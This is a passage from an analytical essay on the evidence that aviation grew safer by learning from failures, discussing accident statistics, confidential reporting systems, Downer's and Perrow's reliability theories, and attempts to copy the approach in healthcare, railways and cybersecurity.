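There is some evidence for each rival explanation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of economic research on airline safety, reports that the accident rate of established US airlines fell by 54 percent between 1970-78 and 1979-85, while the rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent. Better equipment or better maintenance must have caused much of the fall.

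Regulation has also had a fairly clear success. In the late 1970s the FAA tightened its rules on pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and equipment for commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short routes. Their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Most of the improvement came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the causes the new rules addressed.

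The evidence that fear of losing business reduced deaths is weaker. Across 62 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the next trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Before the US government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, a crash had almost no effect on demand for the airline's flights. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash may have lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months, but that estimate is based on only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant.

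Manufacturers can lose more, especially if the regulator intervenes. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed at Chicago in 1979, shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10 percent in four days, and by another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. These figures measure only how investors react to a crash, and an airline's managers may fear one for other reasons.

Even perfect data would not allow a clean split of the credit between investigations and technology, because investigations often create the demand for a technology. Suppose one type of crash kills 100 people a year, and a new warning device would prevent all of these deaths, but airlines will fit it only after an investigation shows that they need it. The deaths would continue without either the device or the investigation, so each explains the whole fall, and the two shares add up to 200 percent. Investigations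 also depend on technology, since investigators learn more from better flight recorders.

Estimating how much learning contributed to the fall in deaths requires specifying what would have happened otherwise. One could ask how many people would have died if manufacturers had made the same technical advances but nobody had investigated crashes, though no country has tested this.

### Deaths were falling before 1976

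The ASRS has a definite starting date, which allows a rough test of its effect. Fatal accidents in the United States fell from about 10 per 100 million miles flown in the 1930s to 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s, according to Issues in Science and Technology. That is a fall of about 11 percent a year, and nearly all of it happened before NASA received its first report.

Accident rates per mile exaggerate the improvement, because flights became longer and most of the danger is near take-off and landing. Oster and colleagues show that take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing take up about 6 percent of flight time but accounted for 51 percent of fatal accidents in 2002-2011. An airline that doubles the length of its flights can nearly halve its accident rate per mile without making any single flight safer.

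But accidents per departure were also falling at most large airlines. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957-60 to 9.1 in 1971-75, and United's fell from 11.5 to 4.6, while Delta's hardly changed.

Rose fitted a trend to the accident rates of large US airlines from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1990. The later rates stayed close to the line, although those for 1987-1990 were slightly above it. She was looking for harm from deregulation, but the ASRS opened only two years before deregulation, so her results also show that accident rates did not visibly fall faster after the ASRS began.

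This is enough to reject the idea that confidential reporting caused most of the long decline, but it is much weaker evidence that reporting had no effect. New sources of information may have helped to keep the decline steady after the obvious hazards were gone. The effect could also be too small to see. If reporting had increased the yearly decline from 7 to 8 percent, the accident rate after ten years would have been only about 10 percent lower than otherwise, which is hard to detect because annual rates vary considerably.

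Deregulation could have made flying more dangerous while reporting made it safer, and the overall trend could still look smooth if the two effects roughly cancelled out. In 1979-86 the risk of death was 1 in 870,000 flights on newly created jet airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. That comparison is shaky, because only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, one each.

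The effect of crash investigation is even harder to judge from timing, because investigation is almost as old as the airlines. The first formal investigation took place in 1912. In 1926 Congress passed the first major US aviation law, which introduced pilot licensing, aircraft certification and traffic rules. The accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of the previous decade's, but nobody can isolate the effect of investigating crashes because the law introduced these other changes together.

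### Do airlines learn from their own failures?

A more direct approach is to test whether airlines have fewer accidents after particular kinds of experience. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997 to see whether an airline learns more from events with several different causes than from events with one simple cause.

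Two coders read the NTSB's reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. The authors then measured the variety of causes with an index:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An event with one cause scores 0, and one with four causes from four different categories scores ln 4, or 1.39. The study averaged each airline's scores over the previous three years, giving recent events more weight. It used this average to predict the next year's accidents and incidents, allowing for the airline's size, age and profits and the number and severity of its earlier events.

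The average was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. If an airline's past events were one standard deviation more varied, it had about 0.88 fewer. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of past events predicted only about 0.2 fewer.

An airline executive gave an example of how variety among accidents might help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the aircraft, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to get flights out on time. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

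The pattern of errors also suggests that airlines learned. Those with more varied experience later had fewer errors by pilots, cabin crew, ground crew and mechanics, but not fewer air traffic control errors or equipment faults. An airline can retrain its own staff but has little control over the other two.

However, the effect did not appear at the largest airlines, which carry most passengers and had only 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, compared with 8.78 at the smaller regional airlines. Airlines with diverse fleets, including the largest, improved as the whole industry gained experience. The study measured that experience by the total miles all airlines had flown, which rises along with better technology, new rules and lessons from other companies' crashes. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of these explanations at the airlines that carry most passengers.

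Much of this research also has a statistical problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) examined a common method that predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. The paper applied the method to 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning could occur. The method still estimated that each past failure reduced the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, a statistically significant result.

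The reason is that every stretch of attempts between two failures consists of successes followed by one failure, so the failure always comes when the total of successes is at its highest for that stretch. In the regression, accumulated successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, and an offsetting effect makes past failures appear protective.

Bennett and Snyder list the airline study among those with a similar design, but they did not reanalyse its data. Its main result may still hold, because it concerns the variety of causes and uses a three-year window instead of running totals. But an airline usually needs several events to have varied causes, and the two measures were closely correlated (0.82). The result needs a new test before anyone relies on its size. When Bennett and Snyder applied a better method to liver transplants, they found little evidence that surgical teams learned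 from failure.

### Which near misses teach airlines something

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied near misses using data on 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category already known to have caused accidents, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015).

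According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), fires on board and ice on the wings met both conditions, but an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary did not. The researchers also cite a Southwest Boeing 737 that made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank in 2000. Such approaches had worked before, but this time the aircraft broke through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

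The finding supports the claim that airlines learn from near misses, but it makes it seem less likely that near misses can replace crashes as a source of lessons. If airlines pay attention mainly to events that resemble past accidents, people may have to die before airlines pay the same attention to a new hazard. CAST's approach has the same weakness because it ranks hazards by past deaths. The study is also observational, so airlines that handled recognised near misses well may simply have been better run.

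Evaluations of the airlines' own reporting programmes provide little evidence about crashes. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) examined how the FAA ran ASAP, which then covered 73 airlines, and found that it was not analysing the reports for national trends. Airlines were describing the same problems, such as missed altitudes and misused checklists, and proposing the same remedies quarter after quarter.

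The inspector general took the repetition as a sign of failure. It could also mean that pilots kept honestly reporting a common error. The auditors could not tell which, because confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the airlines' data. The promise of confidentiality that persuades people to report therefore makes the programme harder to evaluate. *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees*, from the American Institutes for Research, studied how the committees work but did not measure their effect on accidents.

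Delta's pilots left their programme in December 2006 and rejoined in January 2009. A single large airline has so few serious accidents that comparing those two years with others could show almost nothing about the programme's effect. Flight data could support a better test, because an airline can compare thousands of landings before and after a change in training. That would show whether pilots flew better approaches, but researchers would still have to infer the effect on deaths.

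### Safer airlines and safer regions

In 2025, airlines on IATA's audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The gap between IATA members and non-members was wider, at 0.72 against 3.09. Members must pass the audit if they are eligible for it. These gaps are too large to be mere luck, but they don't measure the effect of the audit.

Aircraft type alone could produce most of the first gap. IATA's rates imply that unregistered airlines made a little over 8 million flights in 2025, and that turboprops made about 3.7 million flights worldwide. If unregistered airlines flew all the turboprops, every airline had the average accident rate for the types of aircraft it flew, and the audit had no effect, unregistered airlines would have about 2.4 accidents per million flights and registered ones about 1.0. These rates are almost exactly what IATA observed.

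That is an extreme case, since some registered airlines fly turboprops. Conversely, turboprops could look more dangerous than they are because weaker airlines operate them. One example suggests that management matters whatever the aircraft. In the 1970s, commuter airlines in the network run by Allegheny, a larger carrier, matched the safety record of jet airlines, although commuter airlines in general had far more accidents.

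Selection is another difficulty, because an airline that expects to fail an audit may not apply, and one that can afford to prepare for it can probably also afford newer aircraft and more training. Money does seem to affect safety. In a study of 35 US airlines, Rose found that a rise of five percentage points in operating margin preceded a fall of about 5 percent in the accident rate and more than 15 percent in the fatal accident rate, though later research on profits has had mixed results. A fairer test of the audit would follow the same airlines before and after they joined.

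The regional gaps are larger still, and separating jets from turboprops reduces them without removing them. The table uses IATA's averages for 2021-2025.

| Accidents per million flights | African airlines | World | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aircraft | 9.37 | 1.27 | 7.4 |
| Jets | 5.37 | 0.98 | 5.5 |
| Turboprops | 14.40 | 3.70 | 3.9 |

African countries also complete far fewer accident investigations, so the table fits the view that learning makes flying safer. But a government that cannot pay for investigators may also struggle to pay for inspectors, radar and good runways. Airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of accidents worldwide in 2025, and IATA believes rigid obstacles near runways probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones. Older aircraft may add to the risk. A country that began investigating every crash could still have all these problems.

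### Too few crashes to measure small improvements

Fatal accidents are now so rare that chance dominates the yearly figures. If they happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. With an average of 7 a year:

standard deviation = √7 ≈ 2.6

Even with no change in safety, the world would then have between 3 and 12 fatal accidents in about 94 percent of years, and 8 or more in about 40 percent. IATA's increase from 7 in 2024 to 8 in 2025 is therefore almost no evidence of a change in safety.

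The same arithmetic limits evaluations of a reform. Suppose a new reporting programme prevents a fifth of all fatal accidents worldwide, reducing the average from 7 a year to 5.6. To see a difference of two standard deviations, researchers would need about 26 years of data from before the change and 26 from after it, and airlines would have replaced most of their aircraft over that time.

Smaller groups are even harder to judge, because a few accidents can change their rates so much. In Rose's sample of 35 airlines, World Airways (listed as World Airlines) had two accidents in 1981-85, and its rate was more than 51 per million departures. The next highest rate was 12.5. Even IATA's members had a higher fatality risk than the whole industry in 2024 (0.08 against 0.06), although their risk over five years was only a quarter of the industry's.

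Near misses are more common but hard to interpret. In one month, surveillance equipment at Atlanta's airport detected 21 occasions when aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, while Memphis had 5. But Atlanta was much busier, and it had about 8 such events per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with 30 at Memphis. Even these rates are ambiguous. Claims Journal reports that the researchers asked whether frequent close encounters show that an airport is heading for a collision or that its staff are good at handling aircraft close together.

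### Which links are well supported

The evidence is strongest for the early steps, in which an event reveals a hazard and the hazard is then corrected. In 2017, for example, an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it through ASAP. The FAA learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, leaving only the taxiway lights visible, and the hazard was quickly fixed. Without the crew's account, the landing might have looked like carelessness.

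There is good evidence that some corrections prevent the crashes they target. Terrain warning is the clearest case, because crashes in which pilots unknowingly fly into the ground almost disappeared among aircraft that carried the equipment. The evidence for other corrections is less direct. After Air France flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009, Airbus replaced the speed sensors on its A330s and A340s, and regulators required pilots to train for stalls at high altitude. 2025 was only the second year in which IATA recorded no accidents from loss of control in flight. Better training may have contributed, but so may newer aircraft or good luck.

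The last step in the argument, that individual corrections explain the fall in total deaths, has the least support. Nobody has shown what share of the fall would have happened without investigations and reports, and probably nobody can with the available statistics. The evidence is stronger for crash investigation than for confidential reporting, because some investigations led to changes that nearly eliminated a type of crash. The evidence for reporting is mainly that hazards were found and corrected, with no count of the crashes this prevented.

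## The conditions that let aviation learn from failure

The lessons of a crash are useful only if later aircraft resemble the one that crashed. Airliners meet this condition unusually well. John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, thinks this is why they became so reliable, and why other industries cannot simply copy their reliability.

### Why tests are not enough

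The FAA has to approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, when it has no service record. If a system's failure could cause a crash, the FAA wants that system to average at least a billion flight hours between failures. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that a single copy of the system would take more than 114,000 years to run for that long.

Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the chance that the whole system fails. Suppose a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the aircraft carries two but needs only one. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both parts fail on the same flight is 1 in 100 million.

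Downer doubts both the tests and the calculation. To check that an engine can survive a flock of birds, testers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still disagree about how many birds to use, which species, and how fast to fire them. Nobody can be sure that the test reproduces everything that matters about a real flock. The calculation is doubtful because birds that hit one engine are likely to hit the other as well, and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft.

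Such doubts hardly matter for most machines, but they can invalidate a claim about very rare events. If something has even a one-in-a-million chance of disabling both parts at once, the true risk in the example is about a hundred times the calculated risk.

### How long a demonstration would take

The alternative is to fly the aircraft until its record proves the point. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

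e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/n

To demonstrate a rate below one failure per billion hours, an airline would therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 3 million hours a year, so this would take about 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or nearly 1,600 years.

More test equipment does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a standard ten times stricter, which allows a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be about 114 years.

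The arithmetic also holds only if people notice every failure and future conditions match past ones. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a program whose developer was sure it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of faultless operation without a jammer nearby would not have revealed this dependence.

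The standard of one failure per billion hours is extreme for good reason. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the combined risk is higher.

### Similar aircraft, flown for decades

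Downer's paradox is that airliners appear to be about as reliable in service as these doubtful calculations predict. Even that is hard to confirm. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025. If each lasted two hours, the world's fleet would need about 39 years at that pace to fly 3 billion hours, and no single new model could come close. Engineers can get enough evidence only by combining the records of many models, which makes sense only if the models are alike.

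New airliners resemble earlier ones because manufacturers avoid large changes, a habit that Downer calls design stability. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were both expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers did not adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. In practice, according to Downer, the FAA looks at how earlier airliners performed, checks that the changes will not make the new one perform worse, and expects it to do about as well.

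This method can predict reliability, but to improve it, manufacturers also had to investigate failures and correct their designs. After two de Havilland Comets crashed in the 1950s, investigators found that stress concentrated at the corners of the windows and started cracks, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

Many lessons are much narrower. In 1988 part of the fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines flight 243, an old Boeing 737. Downer (2010) uses the accident in *Anatomy of a disaster* to argue that some failures are nobody's error, because they come from reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Engineers have had to learn, for instance, how metal weakens around a particular pattern of rivets when the aircraft has small manufacturing flaws and flies in damp, salty air. That knowledge is valuable almost exclusively to people building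 similar fuselages.

Concorde shows the risk of abandoning the usual airliner design. It flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. None had a fatal crash for 24 years, until one crashed after taking off from Paris in July 2000. Over its whole service, Concorde had a rate of 20 fatal crashes per million flights.

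Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is too little evidence to show this, since the 95 percent confidence interval for its crash rate runs from about 0.5 to 111 per million. But this uncertainty supports his broader argument, because Concorde retired before anyone could know how safe it was. He makes the same point about nuclear reactors. The world had only about 400 in 2011, and their designs differed widely. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be about a tenth of those needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require.

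Design stability has a weakness, because nobody can say exactly when a change is small. The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that airlines had flown since the 1960s, but it had new software that could push the nose down if one sensor failed. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The long record of earlier 737s was not evidence that the new software was safe, because those aircraft did not have it. Littlewood and Strigini had warned of this problem in 1993. They thought a series of small improvements, each followed by long use, could justify great trust in a simple mechanical design, but that a small change to complex software could easily introduce a new fault.

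### Are some accidents inevitable?

Downer worries about what engineers do not know, while the sociologist Charles Perrow worried more about how the parts of a system affect one another. He called a system "complex" if failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody expected, and "tightly coupled" if trouble spreads before people can stop it.

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) describes an oil tanker that scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The hole happened to be where a tank met the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil.

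Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident, however hard its managers and operators try to prevent one. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare. The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems whose accidents could be catastrophic.

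Perrow put aircraft in the dangerous category, but thought air traffic control had moved away from it. Controllers now keep aircraft well apart on defined routes, so if one has a problem there is usually time to move the others. In *Accidents, Normal*, written soon after 2000, he called commercial flying "about as safe as anything risky can be", but said that growing traffic guaranteed catastrophic air accidents every month, most of them preventable. Traffic grew, but airlines had only about six fatal accidents a year in 2021-2025. Perrow underestimated how many preventable accidents aviation would prevent. This does not refute his theory, which allows inevitable accidents to be very rare and is therefore hard to test.

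Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more hopeful answer. From the mid-1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations: the FAA's air traffic control, the US Navy's aircraft carriers and a Californian nuclear plant. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a history by Roberts, one of the researchers, reports that staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and had several ways to pass on urgent information. In an emergency, the person who knew most made the decision, whatever their rank.

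Unlike aircraft manufacturers, these organisations could not rely on trial and error, because the first error might be catastrophic. Roberts also acknowledges that most of this research studies organisations that already seem reliable. Unreliable ones may have the same habits, so the studies cannot show that the habits prevent disasters.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both Perrow's theory and the high reliability researchers who dispute it. They argue that air traffic control does not disprove the theory, because the system's designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving room between aircraft. The high reliability researchers also observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when officers could cancel flights in bad weather. But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic,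 because he assumed that engineers would make systems safer mainly by adding backups, which increase complexity. Engineers can also simplify a design or remove the hazard.

Their view fits aviation best. Air traffic control is safe partly because people built in room for error, but people can also remove that room, as the FAA did with the helicopter route near Washington.

### Who gains from learning

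Learning from failure is expensive, and people in aviation have several reasons to pay for it. None is sufficient by itself.

An airline cannot hide a crash, but the cause may be less obvious. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing focused on the airline's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). About eight days after the crash, Boeing warned airlines that false sensor data could cause the aircraft's nose to pitch down. A second MAX crashed in March 2019. Near misses attract less attention than crashes, and the public rarely hears about warnings that weren't followed by an accident.

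Pilots share the danger with their passengers, which gives them a strong reason to report hazards. Military pilots also share the danger, yet Downer says military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners because air forces accept more risk to gain an advantage in combat. The people who design aircraft, plan routes and set budgets are usually not on board, so pilots' fear of crashing helps most when unions and reporting systems give pilots influence over those people.

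Manufacturers probably have more to fear from a regulator that can ground their aircraft than from passengers, who can refuse to fly. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024) says the public's perception of safety is as critical as the safety record, but few passengers choose a flight by the type of aircraft, and airlines seem to lose little traffic after a crash.

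A few manufacturers supply most of the world's airlines, so one corrected design can make passengers safer in many countries, though not equally safe. Reason observed that airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews, yet the risk to passengers varied in 1995, and it still varies between countries today. A shared design also spreads the manufacturer's mistakes, as the Boeing 737 MAX did.

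Finally, airlines compete on fares and routes rather than safety, so they lose little by telling one another about a confusing runway. They have more to lose by sharing information that shows they were at fault. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit a mountain in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The chief accident inspector blamed the pilots. A royal commission then accused the airline's management of a cover-up, which it called "an orchestrated litany of lies", according to teaching slides from Northwestern University. Appeal judges later ruled that the commission had not given the accused a fair chance to respond. But the airline clearly had a motive to keep its own mistakes out of the inquiry.

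These incentives can also weaken over time. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out its bolts. Nobody died. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found the mistake alarming because it was so ordinary. Boeing had become reliable by paying to study close calls, accepting findings of fault and giving up tempting innovations. The benefits of such decisions can take decades to appear, so managers who stop making them may look successful for years. Downer cautions against drawing large conclusions from one event, but the two MAX crashes also suggest that Boeing's incentives had weakened.

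### What to look for in another technology

A technology is more likely to become safer by learning from its failures, as aviation did, if these conditions hold:

- Many similar copies are in heavy use. Three divided by the total number of failure-free hours gives the highest failure rate that a clean record cannot rule out.
- New versions differ little from old ones, and someone outside the company checks changes that it describes as small.
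- People notice failures, and enough evidence survives to explain them.
- Society can survive a failure and still has time to correct the cause.
- The system has enough slack for people to stop one error from spreading.
- Somebody can make sure that a correction reaches every copy.
- Those who know what went wrong lose little by revealing it, or an outside body can force them to.
- Companies or governments keep paying for the work through long periods without a disaster.

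## What happened when other industries copied the system

Few other industries meet all of these conditions, but several have copied parts of aviation's system. According to NASA, American healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have modelled reporting systems on the ASRS. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation by the programme's director, lists the important features of the ASRS, from voluntary reporting to a public database. The list does not include investigating events or making anyone correct a hazard, because the NTSB, the airlines and the FAA do that in aviation. Another industry could therefore copy every feature on the list and still have nobody to act on the reports.

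### Medicine

In 2000 NASA agreed to build a version of the ASRS for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals. Staff could send NASA confidential reports, as pilots do. But state boards license American doctors and nurses, so the department could not offer them a waiver like the FAA's for pilots. The hospitals also had an internal programme, in which local teams investigated the causes of serious events and near misses. NASA's system has since closed. No evaluation appears to have measured its effect on patients, so it is unclear whether it failed or simply duplicated the internal programme.

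England's much larger National Reporting and Learning System began collecting incident reports from the whole National Health Service (NHS) in 2003. Its founders hoped hospitals would learn the way airlines do when someone finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft and engineers promptly check every other aircraft of that type.

The Oxford psychologist Carl Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argued that the NHS had copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Airlines can act on a report like the one about the orange wire because they have people who investigate reports and coordinate the response, whereas hospitals mostly built databases. British Airways had 47 filing cabinets full of past investigations in 1989, and in Macrae's view healthcare had copied the record-keeping without the investigations. Patients' falls made up about a fifth of 1.7 million reported incidents,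 though a hospital learns very little from another report of a routine fall.

Macrae thought the only purpose of a report was to start an inquiry. A report that a nurse gave a patient somebody else's medicine is enough to justify an investigation, and the investigators can establish the details. He also objected that hospital staff often had to report to their own managers, whereas airlines usually have a separate safety team that answers to the board.

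His criticism needs to be qualified somewhat, because the ASRS also collects reports in bulk and leaves investigation to others. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply by researchers who had analysed over 50,000 reports from English and Welsh primary care, agreed that collecting more reports was not a good aim in itself, but said it was useful to seek reports from particular groups.

In 2024 the NHS finished replacing the old database with Learn from Patient Safety Events, which is easier to use outside hospitals. A change in the rules for investigations comes closer to what Macrae wanted. Since 2022 the NHS has been moving hospitals to a framework that lets them choose which incidents to study in depth, instead of requiring them to investigate every incident above a set severity.

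England also created a national investigator, an idea Macrae had supported as an adviser to a parliamentary inquiry. It opened in 2017 without legal protection for its evidence and was expected to complete only about 30 national investigations a year. In October 2023 it became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, with powers to enter premises and compel people to give evidence. The law now forbids it from disclosing what witnesses say, except in limited circumstances, such as when the High Court orders it. Critics worried that bereaved families would not learn what staff had said.

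The new body may not stay independent for long. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals, and the government accepted. In aviation, Annex 13 requires the investigator to be independent of the regulator. Nobody has shown that the new body has reduced deaths, but it carries out so few investigations for a whole health service that an effect on national figures would be hard to detect.

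Evans, Cardiff and Sheps (2006), in *High Reliability versus High Autonomy*, doubted that medicine would ever accept aviation's methods, because doctors value their autonomy and, unlike pilots, do not share the fate of the people in their care. The essay puts harmful events at roughly one per hundred cases in healthcare and one per million in aviation. The comparison is loose because many medical events are much less serious than a crash and patients are already ill. The essay describes American anaesthetists as an exception. Partly from fear of lawsuits, they adopted standard equipment, including gas hoses that physically cannot connect to the wrong outlet.

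### Railways

American railways had an unusually strong culture of blame. Under a 1908 law, injured workers can claim compensation only if they show that the railway was negligent, and the amount depends on their own share of the fault. Each side therefore has a financial reason to blame the other.

The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail regulator, began testing its Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007. Railways use "close call" for both near misses and unsafe conditions. Workers send reports to an outside body, now NASA, which removes their names. A team from the union, management and the regulator then looks for causes and sends the railway's managers proposals for changes. The programme combines features of the ASRS and the airlines' ASAP committees.

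*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four trials for about five years each, at parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. The results identify the sites only by number.

| Site | Derailments | Other results | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, freight | Those caused by human error fell 41% | Discipline hearings fell about 90%, according to staff | Withdrew |
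| 2, passenger | Those linked to damaged switches fell 30% during heavy use of the system | Injuries fell 18% during heavy use | Continued |
| 3, passenger | Fell 20%, not statistically significant | Discipline hearings fell 39% | Continued |
| 4, freight | No measured improvement | No improvement in injuries | Withdrew |

Site 2 shows most clearly how reporting could prevent derailments. Crews sometimes drove through a wrongly set switch and damaged it, then tried to fix it themselves to avoid punishment. A later train could derail on the bad repair. Once the programme protected them, crews called a supervisor, and qualified staff repaired the switch immediately. When crews stopped reporting this damage, derailments returned to about their old rate. This reversal makes coincidence less likely than in a simple before-and-after comparison. Recorded switch failures rose, and some people wrongly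 concluded that the railway was becoming more dangerous.

Derailments fell at Site 1, but a similar location on the same railway had no comparable fall. Site 1 also protected workers who reported minor derailments, so its team could study actual failures as well as near misses.

Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per worker as any other site. Many of the reports gave little detail, and some workers seemed to report only for the protection. The local union did not help carry out changes, and the railway disciplined one worker over an offense related to his report, so he lost six months' work. Ranney and colleagues concluded that the content of reports mattered more than their number.

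A good result did not guarantee that a railway would stay in the program. Site 1 left because it doubted that a national database run through NASA would keep the site and its workers anonymous. Site 4 wanted every member of a crew to file a report before any of them could receive protection, but the national unions refused.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that participating railways had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently. It could not separate the programme's effect from that of other changes. Only one railway formally tracked what it had done about reports. Of 232 changes that railways listed, 15.5 percent were engineering changes, while most were administrative or symbolic, such as new instructions and signs.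 NASA took 30 to 90 days to pass on an ordinary report, partly because it held each one for a month to protect the worker's identity.

CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* cites a more favourable analysis by the regulator, which found that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20 percent at railways after they joined, compared with 3 percent at other railways over the same period. However, railways chose whether to join, and most that did were passenger railways, so the difference may have other causes.

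In March 2023, after a derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, released toxic chemicals, the largest freight railways all promised to join the incident reporting programme. By mid-2025 two had begun limited trials and none had fully joined. The railways complained that the programme was slow and would protect repeat offenders, and talks with the unions and the regulator ended without agreement.

One trial covered three terminals at a large freight railway. Workers distrusted it, partly because the company had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026). The team at one terminal corrected some outdated terminology and thought other terminals probably had the same problem, but did not propose changing it there. Similarly, United Airlines did not share its warning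 about Dulles with other airlines in 1974.

### Cybersecurity

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work the next year. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as loosely modelled on the NTSB. Officials and private experts reviewed major incidents and recommended changes. Unlike the NTSB, the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and its members had other jobs. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

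The board completed three reviews. The first examined a flaw in Log4j, free software built into a vast number of other programs. The second covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies with fairly simple tricks. The third, in 2024, covered hackers linked to China who had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture.

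The board had no subpoena power, but it could produce a blunt report when the company cooperated. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate because the government was both a victim and a major customer. A company with less to lose could have refused. The board's private-sector members might also work for a competitor of the company under review, and MeriTalk reported that experts told Congress the board needed a clear recusal process.

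On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its advisory committees, including this board's. The department's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that had hacked nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In May 2025 senators asked the department to re-establish the board, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2025).

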